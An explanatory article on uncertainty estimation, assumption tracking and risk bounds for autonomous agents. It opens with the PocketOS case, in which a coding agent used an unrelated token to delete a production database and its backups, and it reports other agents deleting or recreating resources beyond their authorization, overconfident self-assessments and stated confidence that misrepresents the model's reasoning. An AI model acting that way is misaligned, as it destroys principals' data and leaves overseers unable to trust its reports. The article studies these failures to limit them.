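# Explicit uncertainty and assumption tracking as limits on autonomous action

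## How unstated assumptions and uncertainty lead to harmful actions

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Driverless cars, warehouse robots, aircraft autopilots, some medical devices and software agents built on language models are all autonomous to some degree. They act on incomplete information about their surroundings and what their users want, because sensor readings are noisy, instructions leave things out and records go out of date.

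Engineers limit the resulting damage with two groups of methods. Uncertainty estimation attaches a number or a range to a prediction, so that the system can hold back an action when the prediction is doubtful. Assumption tracking lists the conditions on which an action's safety depends and checks them before or during the action. An *assumption* here is a statement about the world, the task or the system that must be true for an action to be as safe as someone judged it to be. The system itself does not have to represent that statement. For example, a thermostat that switches on a boiler depends on an open flue but holds no information about flues.

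### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The production system is the live one that customers depend on; developers test changes in a separate copy, the staging environment. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day, is the fullest account. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, gave the company's reply in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on most details of how the deletion happened, though both men had an interest in who was blamed.

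According to Crane, the agent was working on a routine staging task when it encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers. The agent needed an API token, a string of characters that authorizes one program to send commands to another. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single delete command, and the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production database. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so the command deleted them too.

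Nobody had asked for a deletion, as Abdelwahab concedes. PocketOS's exact request is harder to establish, because Crane's post describes the task without quoting the instruction. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to motivate a benchmark of vague instructions and traces the deletion to an instruction that did not enforce its staging scope, which goes further than Crane's account supports. The agent did have a written rule against destructive or irreversible commands that the user had not requested. As the agent later quoted it, however, the rule concerned commands in git, the version-control program, so it did not literally cover the call to a cloud provider that carried out the deletion.

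There is even less evidence about what the agent assumed. When Crane demanded an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed that "deleting a staging volume via the API would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether environments shared the volume's identifier. News coverage called this a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that a model generates such a text from patterns in its training data and from the current conversation, and Futurism considers Crane's account not wholly reliable because it relies on the agent's self-diagnosis. Both cautions are fair, because an explanation written afterwards for an angry user is not a record of the computation that led to the command. Railway has not explained how a production volume became the target.

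Railway confirms the command, the token and the immediate deletion, so these facts do not depend on the confession. They are enough to conclude that the deletion would have been harmless, or nearly so, if the volume had belonged to staging alone, if the token had been unable to reach production, or if a copy of the data had survived elsewhere.

People had made some of the same assumptions. Crane writes that he did not know the token carried authority over Railway's whole interface. Abdelwahab answers that the token had account-wide access and that Railway's token-creation flow did not make the right choice obvious. They disagree about whether narrower tokens existed. Crane maintains that no Railway token was limited by environment or resource, while Abdelwahab lists tokens tied to a single project and even to one environment within it. The assumption about backups was easier to check. Railway's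 documentation page *Backups* includes the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", which Crane quoted after the event. An earlier customer, tlonny, had written on Railway's forum, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, about the fear of accidentally wiping production and finding the backups gone. "I thought we were protected," Crane told ABC News, as reported by Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

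On the Saturday, rental customers arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway later restored the data, "apparently in full", and shows Crane's announcement dated 27 April. Crane's first post therefore describes three months of reservations as gone, although they were later recovered. The actual harm was a weekend of disrupted business and emergency work.

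Three months later, Antipov (2026) reported a similar case with a worse outcome in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test environment, and the backups saved only part of the data.

### From observation to action

In a coding agent, a language model proposes a command, a surrounding program runs it and returns the result, and this loop repeats until the task ends. Errors are easier to locate if each turn is divided into five steps: observe, infer, propose, authorize, and act. At PocketOS, the agent observed a credential mismatch. Judging by the later explanation, it inferred that removing a staging volume would clear the fault and affect nothing else. It then proposed the delete command. Railway's servers authorized the command because the token was valid, and carried it out. The mistake occurred at the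 inference step, and authorization did not catch it because the software checked whether the token permitted a deletion but could not check whether anyone at PocketOS wanted one. The same five steps apply to a driverless car, from camera input to braking.

A system's *principal* is the person or organization it acts for, in this case Crane's company. Authority comes from the principal, and a working credential is poor evidence of that authority. Ji and colleagues use a model from NIST, the American standards agency, in which an authorization decision depends not only on who is making the request but also on the action, the object it affects and the environment. The PocketOS command had a valid token but failed on the last three, because nobody had requested a deletion, the volume held live data, and the environment was production.

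In a student essay, *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) distinguishes between the task people authorize in ordinary language, the single operations that software permissions cover, and the outcomes where damage shows up. Huang does not discuss PocketOS, but the distinction fits that case closely. The company authorized a task, the token authorized an operation, and no one had considered the outcome. Having a person confirm each operation closes only part of this gap. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts (cited by Ji and colleagues), which may mean that most requests are harmless or that people have stopped reading them.

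*Overreach* is an action whose target, scope or effect goes beyond what the principal authorized, or beyond the conditions under which someone judged the action safe. It is harmful when it causes damage, and it requires neither malice nor a malfunction. In one of Huang's examples, Amazon's engineers had authorized a tool to help them write code, but it deleted and recreated a cloud environment, causing a thirteen-hour outage. In tests by Ji and colleagues, agents crossed some boundary in more than half of the runs in which they acted. OpenAI dropped the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of overreach. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told Live Science that the model fell short on staying within scope and authorization (*'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*).

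In the same article, Loris Degioanni, technology chief of the security company Sysdig, argues that much of what looks like autonomy is an agent filling in blanks that people left. He has a commercial interest in this view because he sells security products, but it describes the inference step well. Clearer instructions, the remedy it suggests, would not have been enough in another of Huang's cases. A researcher at Meta told an email agent to suggest deletions and take no action until she said so. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. Her instruction was explicit, but the assumption that it would still be in force when the agent acted was wrong.

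How much harm an overreach does depends heavily on its *reversibility*, meaning how completely, how quickly and with how much effort or expense someone can undo its effects. The same command can be easier to undo through one route than another. Customers who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds, but a deletion through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once. (Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to both.) The harm also depends on whether the people affected know that recovery is possible. Railway had off-site disaster backups all along, but for two days PocketOS could not plan around them, and data restored after the weekend does not help a rental desk with a queue on Saturday morning.

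### Two kinds of ignorance

*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information could reduce it. Whether a given volume belongs to staging is settled before the agent acts, and looking up the identifier would remove most of the doubt. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from chance in the process itself, such as whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb in the next second or whether a network connection will drop halfway through a write. It would remain even with a better-informed model. How an uncertainty is classified depends on the model in use. Disk failure looks like pure chance to an operator who knows only the average failure rate, but it becomes partly predictable once she reads the drive's error counts. Verification is worth the effort when the uncertainty is epistemic. It does little to reduce aleatoric uncertainty, so the designer has to rely on wider safety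 margins, smaller stakes or a way to undo the action.

Whether a system represents a doubt at all also matters, because its risk estimates can depend on assumptions it never questioned. Suppose an agent estimates a 0.1% chance that a delete command will damage anything, assuming that the volume is a staging volume. If it is a production volume, the estimate does not apply. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, does not fix this. Even if the agent's 0.1% estimates have proved accurate over ten thousand staging deletions, that record does not show that they would be accurate for production volumes.

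In principle, a properly built model can avoid this blind spot by assigning a probability to "this volume is production" and averaging over both cases, and a system that can do this should. But the larger model still rests on assumptions, starting with the list of possibilities it averages over. Keeping the conditions separate also makes them easier to check, because a person or a program can verify "the token works only in staging" in a few seconds but can't do the same for a single number that combines every condition.

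### How assumption failures add to the risk

A short piece of probability joins the risk that a model expresses to the risk that its assumptions are false. Let H be the event that an action causes harm, and let A be the event that all the listed assumptions hold. Write P(H|A) for the probability of harm given that A holds. Any harm occurs either with A true or with A false, so

P(H) = P(H|A) × P(A) + P(H|not A) × P(not A).

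Neither P(A) nor P(H|not A) can exceed 1. Putting 1 in place of each can only raise the right-hand side, which gives

P(H) ≤ P(H|A) + P(not A).

Now let the separate assumptions be A₁, A₂ and so on up to Aₙ. A is false when at least one of them is false. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, because the sum counts every overlap more than once. Mathematicians know this as Boole's inequality. Hence

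P(not A) ≤ P(not A₁) + P(not A₂) + … + P(not Aₙ).

The derivation nowhere requires the failures to be independent of one another.

This example resembles the PocketOS case only in structure, and its numbers are invented. An agent proposes to delete a volume. The chance of harm is 0.001 if all the assumptions behind the deletion are true, but three of them may be false.

| Source of risk | Invented probability | Bound without this term |
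|---|---|---|
| Harm although all assumptions hold | 0.001 | 0.035 |
| The target is not staging | 0.01 | 0.026 |
| No separate backup exists | 0.005 | 0.031 |
| The credential reaches beyond staging | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| Sum (bound on the probability of harm) | 0.036 | |

The bound is 0.036, or 3.6%, and the assumptions contribute 0.035 of it. A better model that cut the agent's own risk estimate of 0.001 tenfold would lower the bound only to 0.0351. A quick check of the token's permissions that reduced the last failure probability from 0.02 to 0.001 would lower it to 0.017. If the principal tolerates a 1% risk, the agent's estimate of 0.1% is well within that limit, but the bound exceeds it. Nobody has yet shown the action to be safe enough, though the true risk may be well below the bound.

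The bound is loose mainly because it treats every failed assumption as certain to cause harm. In the example, a token confined to staging would block the deletion of a production volume, and a separate backup would turn a permanent loss into an outage. If permanent loss required all three failures together, its probability could not exceed that of the least likely failure, 0.005. Multiplying the three probabilities gives one in a million, but this is valid only if the failures are independent, and there is little reason to think they are. A single misunderstanding of how a cloud provider separates its environments could make the first and third assumptions wrong at once.

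PocketOS also shows why someone has to define H before doing the calculation. Because Railway had off-site copies, the assumption that a separate backup existed was true, although nobody at the company knew it. No harm occurred if H means "permanent loss of data", but it did if H means "customers cannot work on Saturday". An inequality about a yes-or-no event does not measure how much these two harms differ in size.

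Its most serious weakness concerns unlisted assumptions. Suppose the people who supplied the figure of 0.001 also assumed, without saying so, some condition U, such as that someone can cancel a deletion within 48 hours. They then estimated the probability of harm given both A and U. The inequality requires P(H|A), which also covers the cases where U is false and may be as large as P(H|A and U) + P(not U|A). The mathematics is still valid, but the number put into it is too small, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error. An assumption can also be true when someone checks it and false by the time the action runs, so some systems add runtime monitors that keep testing a condition during operation.

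The listed inputs are also estimates. A token either can reach production or it can't, so a probability of 0.02 describes either what someone knows about the token or the share of similar tokens that turned out to have broader access than their owners believed. Before the deletion, the probability that the token could delete a production volume was close to zero for Crane, but it was 1 for anyone at Railway who had looked up the token's access level. Few organizations keep the records needed to estimate how often tokens have broader access than their owners believe, and the person who supplies the figure is often the one who made the assumption.

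## Representing what a system does not know

In the deletion example, the agent's risk estimate of 0.001 was given. A real system has to produce such an estimate, and its method determines which kinds of ignorance the estimate can reflect.

### Posteriors, ensembles and intervals

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of an unknown quantity, and updates it with data to give a posterior distribution. Suppose a company wants to know how often its API tokens reach production when their owners believe they can't. It audits 20 tokens and finds no such case. If the prior treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the posterior mean is 1/22, or 4.5%. After 200 clean audits, the mean is 1/202, about 0.5%, and the posterior is much narrower. The calculation assumes that the next token resembles the audited ones. If someone created that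 token through a different menu with different defaults, the posterior can be narrow and wrong.

When the unknown quantity is a predictive model's parameters, the posterior also separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The separation uses entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is (a fair coin has an entropy of one bit):

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + mutual information between outcome and parameters

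The first term on the right is the aleatoric part. The mutual information is the epistemic part, and it grows as the candidate models' predictions diverge. If two equally probable models both give a 50% chance that a network connection will drop, the one bit of total uncertainty is all aleatoric. If one model gives a 0% chance that a volume is in production and the other gives 100%, the average is again 50%, but the one bit is all epistemic.

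For language models, it is hard to compute uncertainty from missing knowledge separately from uncertainty due to chance. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that an operator has one trained model and no distribution over alternatives. Treating that model as the whole posterior sets the mutual information to zero, so all remaining uncertainty is attributed to chance, even where the model lacks a fact.

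An ensemble approximates the posterior with a handful of models that differ in their random starting points or training samples. Each receives the same input, and the spread of their outputs measures uncertainty. This takes several times as much computing as one model. It also misses errors that the members share, as models trained on the same data often do. Because training several large language models is expensive, researchers usually vary a small set of added weights instead.

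A probability interval shows how much an estimate depends on the prior. In the token audit, the 4.5% figure depends on both the 20 audits and the choice of a flat prior. The statistician Peter Walley's method instead uses a family of priors, each with the weight of two imaginary audits, ranging from "both tokens were fine" to "both were too broad". The posterior mean then lies between 0 and 2/22, or 9.1%, after 20 clean audits, and between 0 and 1% after 200. The width of the interval shows how little evidence there is, which a single figure does not. However, if the company tolerates a rate of 5%, the wider interval extends to both sides of that limit, so the company needs a further rule, such as acting on the worst case, to decide whether to proceed. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) suggests this kind of imprecise probability for agents that receive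 unreliable evidence, though its own tests use only single scores.

### Signals from a language model

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every candidate token before it selects one. Multiplying the selected tokens' probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. The model computes the token probabilities anyway, but many commercial providers do not reveal them. They also mix doubt about facts with doubt about wording. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, yet a model that divides its probability between them appears unsure. Longer answers are less probable simply because they contain more tokens, so a score based on these probabilities may seem to detect errors when it is detecting length.

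Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, ignoring differences in wording. A program samples several answers to one question, groups those that imply each other, and computes the entropy over the groups. Suppose ten samples about a volume all differ in wording, but eight mean that it belongs to staging and two that it belongs to production. The entropy is 3.3 bits over the ten strings but only 0.72 bits over the two meanings. The method requires ten answers instead of one, and it misses a mistake that the model repeats in all ten, because the entropy is then zero. The grouping is also hard to apply to actions. Lin and colleagues note that two different database queries can return the same result, and that two identical calls can have different effects if the environment changes between them.

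An easier way to estimate a model's confidence is to prompt it for a number from 0 to 100. This works through any interface because the model writes the number as part of its output. However, the number depends on the prompt's wording, and models tend to give high, round numbers.

A fourth signal comes from the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes. A probe is a small classifier, trained on examples with known answers, that uses activations to estimate the probability that the output is correct. Activations can contain information that the text lacks. For example, researchers have used small probes to separate questions that have no answer from questions that a larger model could answer. Probes require access to the activations, which users of commercial models rarely have. Lin and colleagues classified 120 papers and found none that tested whether a probe trained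 on factual questions also predicts wrong actions in long runs.

### Calibration and ranking

All these scores need testing against outcomes. Let pᵢ be the predicted probability that action i fails, and let yᵢ be 1 if it failed and 0 otherwise. Three measures are standard.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. For each bin, it takes the absolute gap between the average prediction and the share of actions that failed. It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions, so the best possible score is zero. The result depends on the choice of bins, sometimes enough to change which of two methods looks better.

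The *Brier score* is the average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)², so lower is better. It needs no bins and reflects both calibration and the ability to separate failures from successes.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

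The five invented actions below show how far these measures can disagree.

| Action | Outcome | Risk according to score A | Risk according to score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Succeeded | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 2 | Succeeded | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 3 | Succeeded | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Failed | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 5 | Failed | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| ECE (ten equal bins) | | 0.354 | 0 |
| Brier score | | 0.335 | 0.240 |
| AUROC | | 1.0 | 0.5 |

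Score A ranks both failures as riskier than all the successes, so its AUROC is perfect. But it is poorly calibrated, with an average prediction of 4.6% when two of the five actions failed. A rule that allowed any action with a predicted risk below 10% would let both failures through. With enough recorded outcomes, an engineer could fix this by rescaling the score. Score B predicts the overall failure rate, 40%, for every action, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between actions. Rescaling can't fix this because every action would still get the same score.

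The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Taubenfeld and others in which methods with good overall calibration often did poorly at separating right from wrong reasoning on a single question. An agent that only has to pick the best of several candidate answers just needs to rank them correctly. It also needs calibrated confidence estimates if it has to compare a proposed deletion with a fixed risk limit.

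### From one answer to a run of actions

Most of these methods and measures come from research on single questions, but an agent takes many steps, so small risks accumulate. If each step independently succeeds with probability 0.99, a run of 10 steps succeeds about 90% of the time, a run of 50 steps about 61%, and a run of 100 steps about 37%.

The steps are seldom independent, because each builds on earlier output, so calibrated confidence in each step does not guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole run. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin. Suppose two steps both succeed when a fair coin lands heads and both fail when it lands tails. A confidence of 50% in each step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two gives 25%, but the run succeeds half the time. If instead the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the confidences and their product are unchanged, but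 the run never succeeds. On ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent finds and moves objects, errors tended to cluster in the same runs. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but all 20 steps succeeded in 62% of runs.

Each action returns an observation, such as an error message or a search result, that the agent's own model did not generate. Oh and colleagues therefore divide the uncertainty of a run into uncertainty in the initial request, in each action and in each observation. An agent's token probabilities are a poor measure of the uncertainty in observations. When the researchers had the agent's model score messages from a simulated user, its scores differed markedly from those of the model that had written the messages.

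Observations can reduce uncertainty too. In one of their examples, an agent that books flights does not know the traveller's dates, budget or tolerance for layovers. Sampling from the model cannot reveal them, because only the traveller knows them, but one question might settle all three. A method that adds up or averages uncertainty over the steps cannot represent this drop. In their tests on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, a plain running average of uncertainty failed to separate successful from failed runs, and in the telecom tasks it fell more steeply towards the end of failed runs.

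The taxonomy by Lin and colleagues lists five sources of an agent's uncertainty. Two are the classical ones, aleatoric and epistemic. To these it adds unreliable tools and environments, errors that accumulate over a run, and false consensus between agents that rely on each other's claims. The classification is useful because the remedies differ: an ambiguous request calls for a question to the user, a missing fact for a search, a flaky tool for a second query, and an early mistake for a new plan. A single number such as "70% confident" gives no indication of which remedy applies. (The taxonomy files an ambiguous request under aleatoric uncertainty. By the definitions used here it is epistemic whenever the user could clear it up.)

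Measuring any of this requires knowing which steps were right, and few test sets record that. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks and found four with labels for every turn.

### Comparisons of estimators on agents

The same team ran a small trial on τ²-bench with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 to test whether token probability, token entropy and stated confidence predict a run's success or failure. Each signal was averaged over the run, and the AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.69.

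In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison of five open-weight models, from 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on three sets of hard research questions, with eight attempts per question. The agent gave a confidence from 0 to 100 at each step, and they also computed four measures from token probabilities. The confidence stated at the last step separated right from wrong answers well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. For two models, they also compared it with agreement across the eight attempts. Stated confidence was generally better, although a version of semantic entropy did better on one of the three sets.

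Halfway through a run, however, no signal averaged above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to changes of direction. On BrowseComp, a test of persistent web searching, the agent dropped one line of search for another at least once in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 switches. Confidence in an abandoned search is weak evidence about the answer the agent eventually finds. This is a serious limitation for actions like the PocketOS deletion, where the damage occurs mid-run, before a good estimate is available.

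*From Sequence to Structure* (2026) gives a different reason for weak results on long tasks, which is that the signs of failure lie in how steps relate to each other. In its data, the step at which a run failed typically came close to repeating earlier ones. Sequence probability and stated confidence miss such loops because they concern only the text the model is currently producing.

Lin and colleagues looked at calibration as well as ranking. At every step of a run, they asked the agent for the probability that the whole task would succeed and compared these forecasts with the outcomes. The first test used 300 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several articles, and allowed up to six steps. The second used ALFWorld and allowed up to 50 steps. The table gives the average forecast minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so a positive number means overconfidence.

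| Task and model | Success rate | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

The forecasts in all four rows shift towards overconfidence, partly because long runs are mostly ones that are going badly. With Qwen on HotpotQA, 77% of the runs that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the limit, and the agent's forecasts did not fall to match. Pooling all steps hides this pattern because early underconfidence offsets late overconfidence, so the overall calibration error for that model was a modest 0.125. Rescaling the forecasts against known outcomes reduced this error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

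Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the set, answered more questions correctly than Qwen, but its calibration error, 0.248, was twice as high. Its figure for late steps is based on only 13 forecasts because it usually finished within three steps.

The researchers also built a baseline that used only the number of steps so far. For Qwen on HotpotQA, it was better calibrated than the agent's own forecast, with an error of 0.046, and slightly worse at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.56 against 0.59. Those differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the baseline had the advantage of being fitted to outcomes. On ALFWorld, the step count ranked runs and the agent's forecast did not, while the reverse was true with Gemini. The researchers describe their experiments as a demonstration of a measuring protocol and not as a ranking of methods, which is fair given how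 much the results vary between models.

When Qwen made its first error in an ALFWorld run, its stated confidence in that action averaged 86%. Only 10% of runs with such an error succeeded. For Llama, the figures were 84% and 8%.

### Coding agents that predict their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied whether a coding agent can estimate whether its work will pass the tests. They gave 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software projects, to GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A second agent using the same model estimated the probability of success. It could read the code but not run it. One version made its estimate before the work began, from the task description and the existing code. Another looked at the unfinished work at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. A third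 reviewed the finished change, and a fourth was told to look for bugs in that change before giving a number.

After attempting the tasks, the GPT agent estimated its chance of success at 73% on average, but its actual success rate was 35%. Gemini estimated 77% and succeeded 22% of the time, and Claude estimated 61% and succeeded 27% of the time. Overconfidence was more common than underconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 0.3.

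| Model | ECE / AUROC before the work | After the work | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.35 / 0.62 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.30 / 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.77 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.53 / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 / 0.64 | 0.37 / 0.55 | 0.24 / 0.64 |

For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than estimates made after it, although the later reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking change distracts from the difficulty of the task. When the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the model first estimated a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, which was that the agent could not look up the exact setting name. The reviewer saw a tidy implementation and estimated 82%, but the change failed. With only 100 tasks, the differences in ranking could be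 due to chance.

Estimates of success made during the work fell as the runs went on. Claude's average dropped from 58% to 17%, below its real success rate. But the estimates fell about as much in runs that later succeeded as in runs that failed, so the drop barely helped predict which runs would succeed.

Asking the agents to look for bugs improved calibration for every model but roughly doubled the cost, from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. GPT's calibration improved only because its estimates fell overall, by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failed ones. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further on failed tasks than on successful ones, as they should if the agents were finding real bugs, but neither difference was statistically significant. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated scores to observed success rates, reduced the expected calibration error of the ordinary reviews to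 0.01, but it needs recorded outcomes, which a new deployment lacks.

The study also shows that models in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. After the search for bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

These AUROCs are far below the 0.85 that Li and colleagues found at the end of research tasks, most likely because the available evidence differs. A search agent has good reason to be confident if it has found a page matching every clue in the question, and to doubt its answer if it has found nothing. A reviewer who cannot run the code must judge it by appearance. Newer models have replaced the three that Kaddour and colleagues tested, and a model that passes more of the tasks would show a smaller gap even if its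 predictions were no better informed.

### The weakness of self-report

A structural problem with stated confidence is that it comes from the system being examined. If an agent has misread which environment a volume belongs to, the misreading affects both the command it proposes and its confidence in that command. Using a different model as the judge does not necessarily help. In a side test by Kaddour and colleagues on 25 tasks, every pairing of models was overconfident. GPT rated its own changes higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's changes higher than its own, giving them an average of 91%.

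A stated confidence figure also may not describe the computation behind an action. Lin and colleagues cite experiments by Turpin and others in which a hidden feature of the prompt changed a model's answer, while the model's written reasoning gave a different, plausible justification. A model generates its confidence figure the same way it writes its reasoning. Lin and colleagues also cite work finding that models adjust such reports to what the person asking seems to prefer.

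Developers commonly train models to produce answers that people rate highly, and several studies in the same review found that this made stated confidence less reliable and more inflated. Training can also aim at honesty. One method, R-tuning, first records which questions a model answers correctly, then trains it to add "sure" to those answers and "unsure" to the rest. These labels give the model a real pattern to learn because they come from its actual performance. A model could satisfy a cruder reward for modest claims by lowering every confidence number. GPT lowered its numbers in this way when the prompt asked for bugs, and its stated confidence became more accurate on average, but it was no better at telling good changes from bad ones.

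Developers can detect this by measuring both calibration and ranking before and after training, on tasks the model has not seen. If calibration error (ECE) falls but ranking (AUROC) does not change, the model has learned to state lower confidence but is no better at recognizing its errors. Even a good result applies only to tasks like those in the test. For some assumptions, such as which environment a volume belongs to, the cloud provider's records are better evidence than the agent's confidence.

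## Setting a tested limit on the error rate of autonomous actions

A confidence score can be useful even if it is badly calibrated, because an operator can measure on recorded actions how much harm results from trusting it. In *selective prediction*, the system acts directly when its risk score is at or below a threshold. Otherwise it abstains, which may mean asking, verifying, handing over or stopping. *Selective risk* is the average loss among the actions the system executes directly, with each loss between 0 (no harm) and 1 (the worst harm considered). The *direct-execution rate* is the share of proposed actions it executes directly. The operator wants the highest direct-execution rate that keeps selective risk below a chosen target.

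### A threshold with a margin

The operator first fixes a list of K candidate thresholds, then collects calibration actions with known outcomes. For each threshold, n is the number of calibration actions it would let through, and the observed loss is their average loss. A low average may be luck, so the operator adds a margin and accepts the threshold only if

observed loss + √(ln(K/δ)/(2n)) ≤ target.

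Here δ is the accepted probability of approving any threshold whose true selective risk is above the target. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent losses between 0 and 1, the probability that their average falls more than m below the true mean is at most e^(−2nm²). Setting this bound equal to δ/K and solving for m gives the margin. Dividing by K keeps the total probability of a wrong approval at or below δ, because by Boole's inequality that total is at most the sum of the probabilities for the K thresholds.

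Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, tested this rule in a simulation of tool-using agents, with K = 20, δ = 0.1 and 40,000 calibration actions. The agent would have carried out about 27,640 of them (69.1%) directly. The margin is √(ln 200 / 55,280), or about 0.0098 (0.98%), so the rule cannot approve a target of 0.5% even if none of the 27,640 actions did harm. Approving that target would take about 106,000 harmless actions.

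The agent's true selective risk, known from the simulator, was 0.48%, but the rule approved the unrestricted agent only for targets of 1.5% and above. With a stricter threshold, it approved a target of 1.4% but nothing lower. The rule was very conservative but safe, since true selective risk never exceeded an approved target. With four times as many records, the margin halves, and the rule approved a target of 0.9%.

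Much of this caution comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't account for losses being rare. A simpler calculation works when each action either succeeds or fails and a single threshold is fixed in advance. If each action fails independently with probability p, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Zero failures in n trials therefore give a 95% upper limit on p of about 3/n, so 600 trials without a failure support a limit of 0.5%. One failure among the 600 would raise the limit to about 0.8%.

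Another option is the empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the observed variance of the losses. With the CASEL figures, its margin would be at most about 0.002. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compared such bounds on 716 combinations of language model, dataset, confidence score and target, covering data extraction, question answering and classification. At strict targets, 51 combinations were approved with Hoeffding's bound, 72 with Bernstein's and 80 with a third method, based on betting.

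Most combinations failed because the models made too many errors, which a better statistical method cannot fix. Suppose a system fails on a share μ of all cases and acts on a share p, and the target failure rate among the cases it acts on is α. Failures it acts on can then make up at most αp of all cases, and failures it holds back at most 1 − p. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), and the system must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of cases. With a 24% failure rate and a 10% target, it must abstain on at least 15.6%. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested failed on 65% to 78% of their tasks. A 10% limit would require withholding at least 61% to 76% of their work, even if the score used to tell good work from bad were perfect.

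### Conformal prediction

A threshold on a risk score gives a yes or no to one proposed action. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, instead produces a *prediction set*. This is a set of candidate answers built to contain the right one with a chosen probability, called the set's *coverage*. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version, which needs a trained model and some fresh cases with known answers.

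Take an agent that has to identify a storage volume's environment, with 19 calibration volumes and a desired coverage of 90% (all figures invented).

1. For each calibration volume, compute a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. With n = 19 that is the 18th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
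3. For a new volume, include every answer whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model assigns a 95% probability to staging, 4% to production and 1% to development, the set contains only staging. If it assigns 80%, 17% and 3%, the set contains both staging and production, and the agent should check before it deletes anything.

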